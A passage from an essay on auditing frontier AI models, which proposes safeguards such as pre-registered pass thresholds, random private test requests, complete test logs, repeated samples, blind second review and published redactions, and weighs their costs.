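| Draw the tasks | The developer picks tasks its model does well on | Mathematics |
| Require a list of every test run | Bad results go missing | Evidence from drug trials that they do |
| Repeat a sample | Reported results are wrong | Randomised evidence from Gujarat, as part of a package |
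| Have a second team review the results | Officials favour people they know or have helped | Indirect evidence from inspectors and loan officers |
| Publish disagreements and redactions | Objections disappear | Individual cases |

Before the demonstration, the officials write down what result would make them reject the company's claim. If the claim is that the model complies with no more than 1% of harmful requests, they might plan to make 300 requests and reject the claim if the model complies with eight or more. A model that complies with 1% of requests would fail this test about 1% of the time, and one that complies with 5% would pass it less than 2% of the time. Without a number agreed in advance, an official who likes the team could see nine failures and attribute them to chance. Officials can still follow up surprises, but Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to explain any change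 to the plan and report later exploration separately.

The officials then draw the 300 requests at random from a private collection, including ways around the safeguards that the developer hasn't seen. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company can see each request, which may make that request useless for the next test. Brundage and colleagues want companies to agree not to keep such requests or train on them without permission. They also suggest planting marked data that could later reveal whether a model had trained on the requests.

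Next, the company lists every test it has run on the same question, including those it abandoned. Engineers often try things informally, so the officials need to define what counts as a test. They might count every run on a named set of tasks since a certain date, and ask a senior employee to sign the list. An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation can't force a company to do this, but it can refuse to give the company the benefit of the doubt. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to decide, so that a company could not pass by withholding evidence.

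The officials then pick 30 of the company's reported results at random and repeat those tests. If 10% of the reported results were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one wrong result about 96% of the time. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the officials should run each test several times before they call a result wrong. Ideally they would use their own equipment, but a company may not be willing to let its most valuable model leave the building. The next best option is to operate the company's machines themselves. After the release, they should send some of the same requests to the public product to check that it behaves like the model they tested.

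A second team that has had no contact with the company then judges the same records, with the company's name removed, before seeing the first team's conclusion. Reading the records takes less inside knowledge than collecting them, so this team could include statisticians, security specialists from other industries or staff from another country's institute.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar panel, mainly for findings that a company disputes. But companies will rarely dispute a favourable finding, so a panel that heard only disputes would mostly soften findings. Kalkar and colleagues also want the body that oversees evaluators to check some evaluations at random, which would catch findings that are too favourable.

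Finally, the oversight body publishes any disagreement between the teams and marks what it left out. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to control the text and say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would require the public version to describe and justify each redaction, and officials could challenge those they thought too broad. Von Knebel describes two regulators in Peru that publish the comments they receive on new rules and explain why they accepted or rejected each one. An oversight body could do the same with the changes a developer asks for, so that readers would see which findings it softened and why.

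### The costs

The six steps take time, and a warning that arrives after several weeks may be too late. Only a finding that a model is safe should have to wait for all of them. A tester who finds a serious danger should be able to report it the same day, before anyone has repeated the test. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception, which requires a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Some warnings will be wrong, but officials can withdraw a false alarm more easily than they can undo the harm from a model they wrongly called safe.

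Strict rules about personal ties could also exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. Von Knebel adds that restrictions on later jobs make it harder to recruit good staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a company could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties. The six steps lose less expertise than rotation because the first team can keep the people who know the developer best, and only the second team has to consist of strangers.

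The most serious drawback is that developers may share less. METR learned as much as it did about Anthropic because the company gave it access, and a company that faces a demand for every test result may decide not to give anyone access. An institute without legal powers can start with the steps that need no permission. It can write down its questions and thresholds and, if its confidentiality terms allow, have a second team review the evidence it gets. To get developers to agree to the other steps, its strongest leverage is probably its own approval. Developers want to say that a government has tested their models, and the institute can refuse to say anything reassuring in public until they agree.
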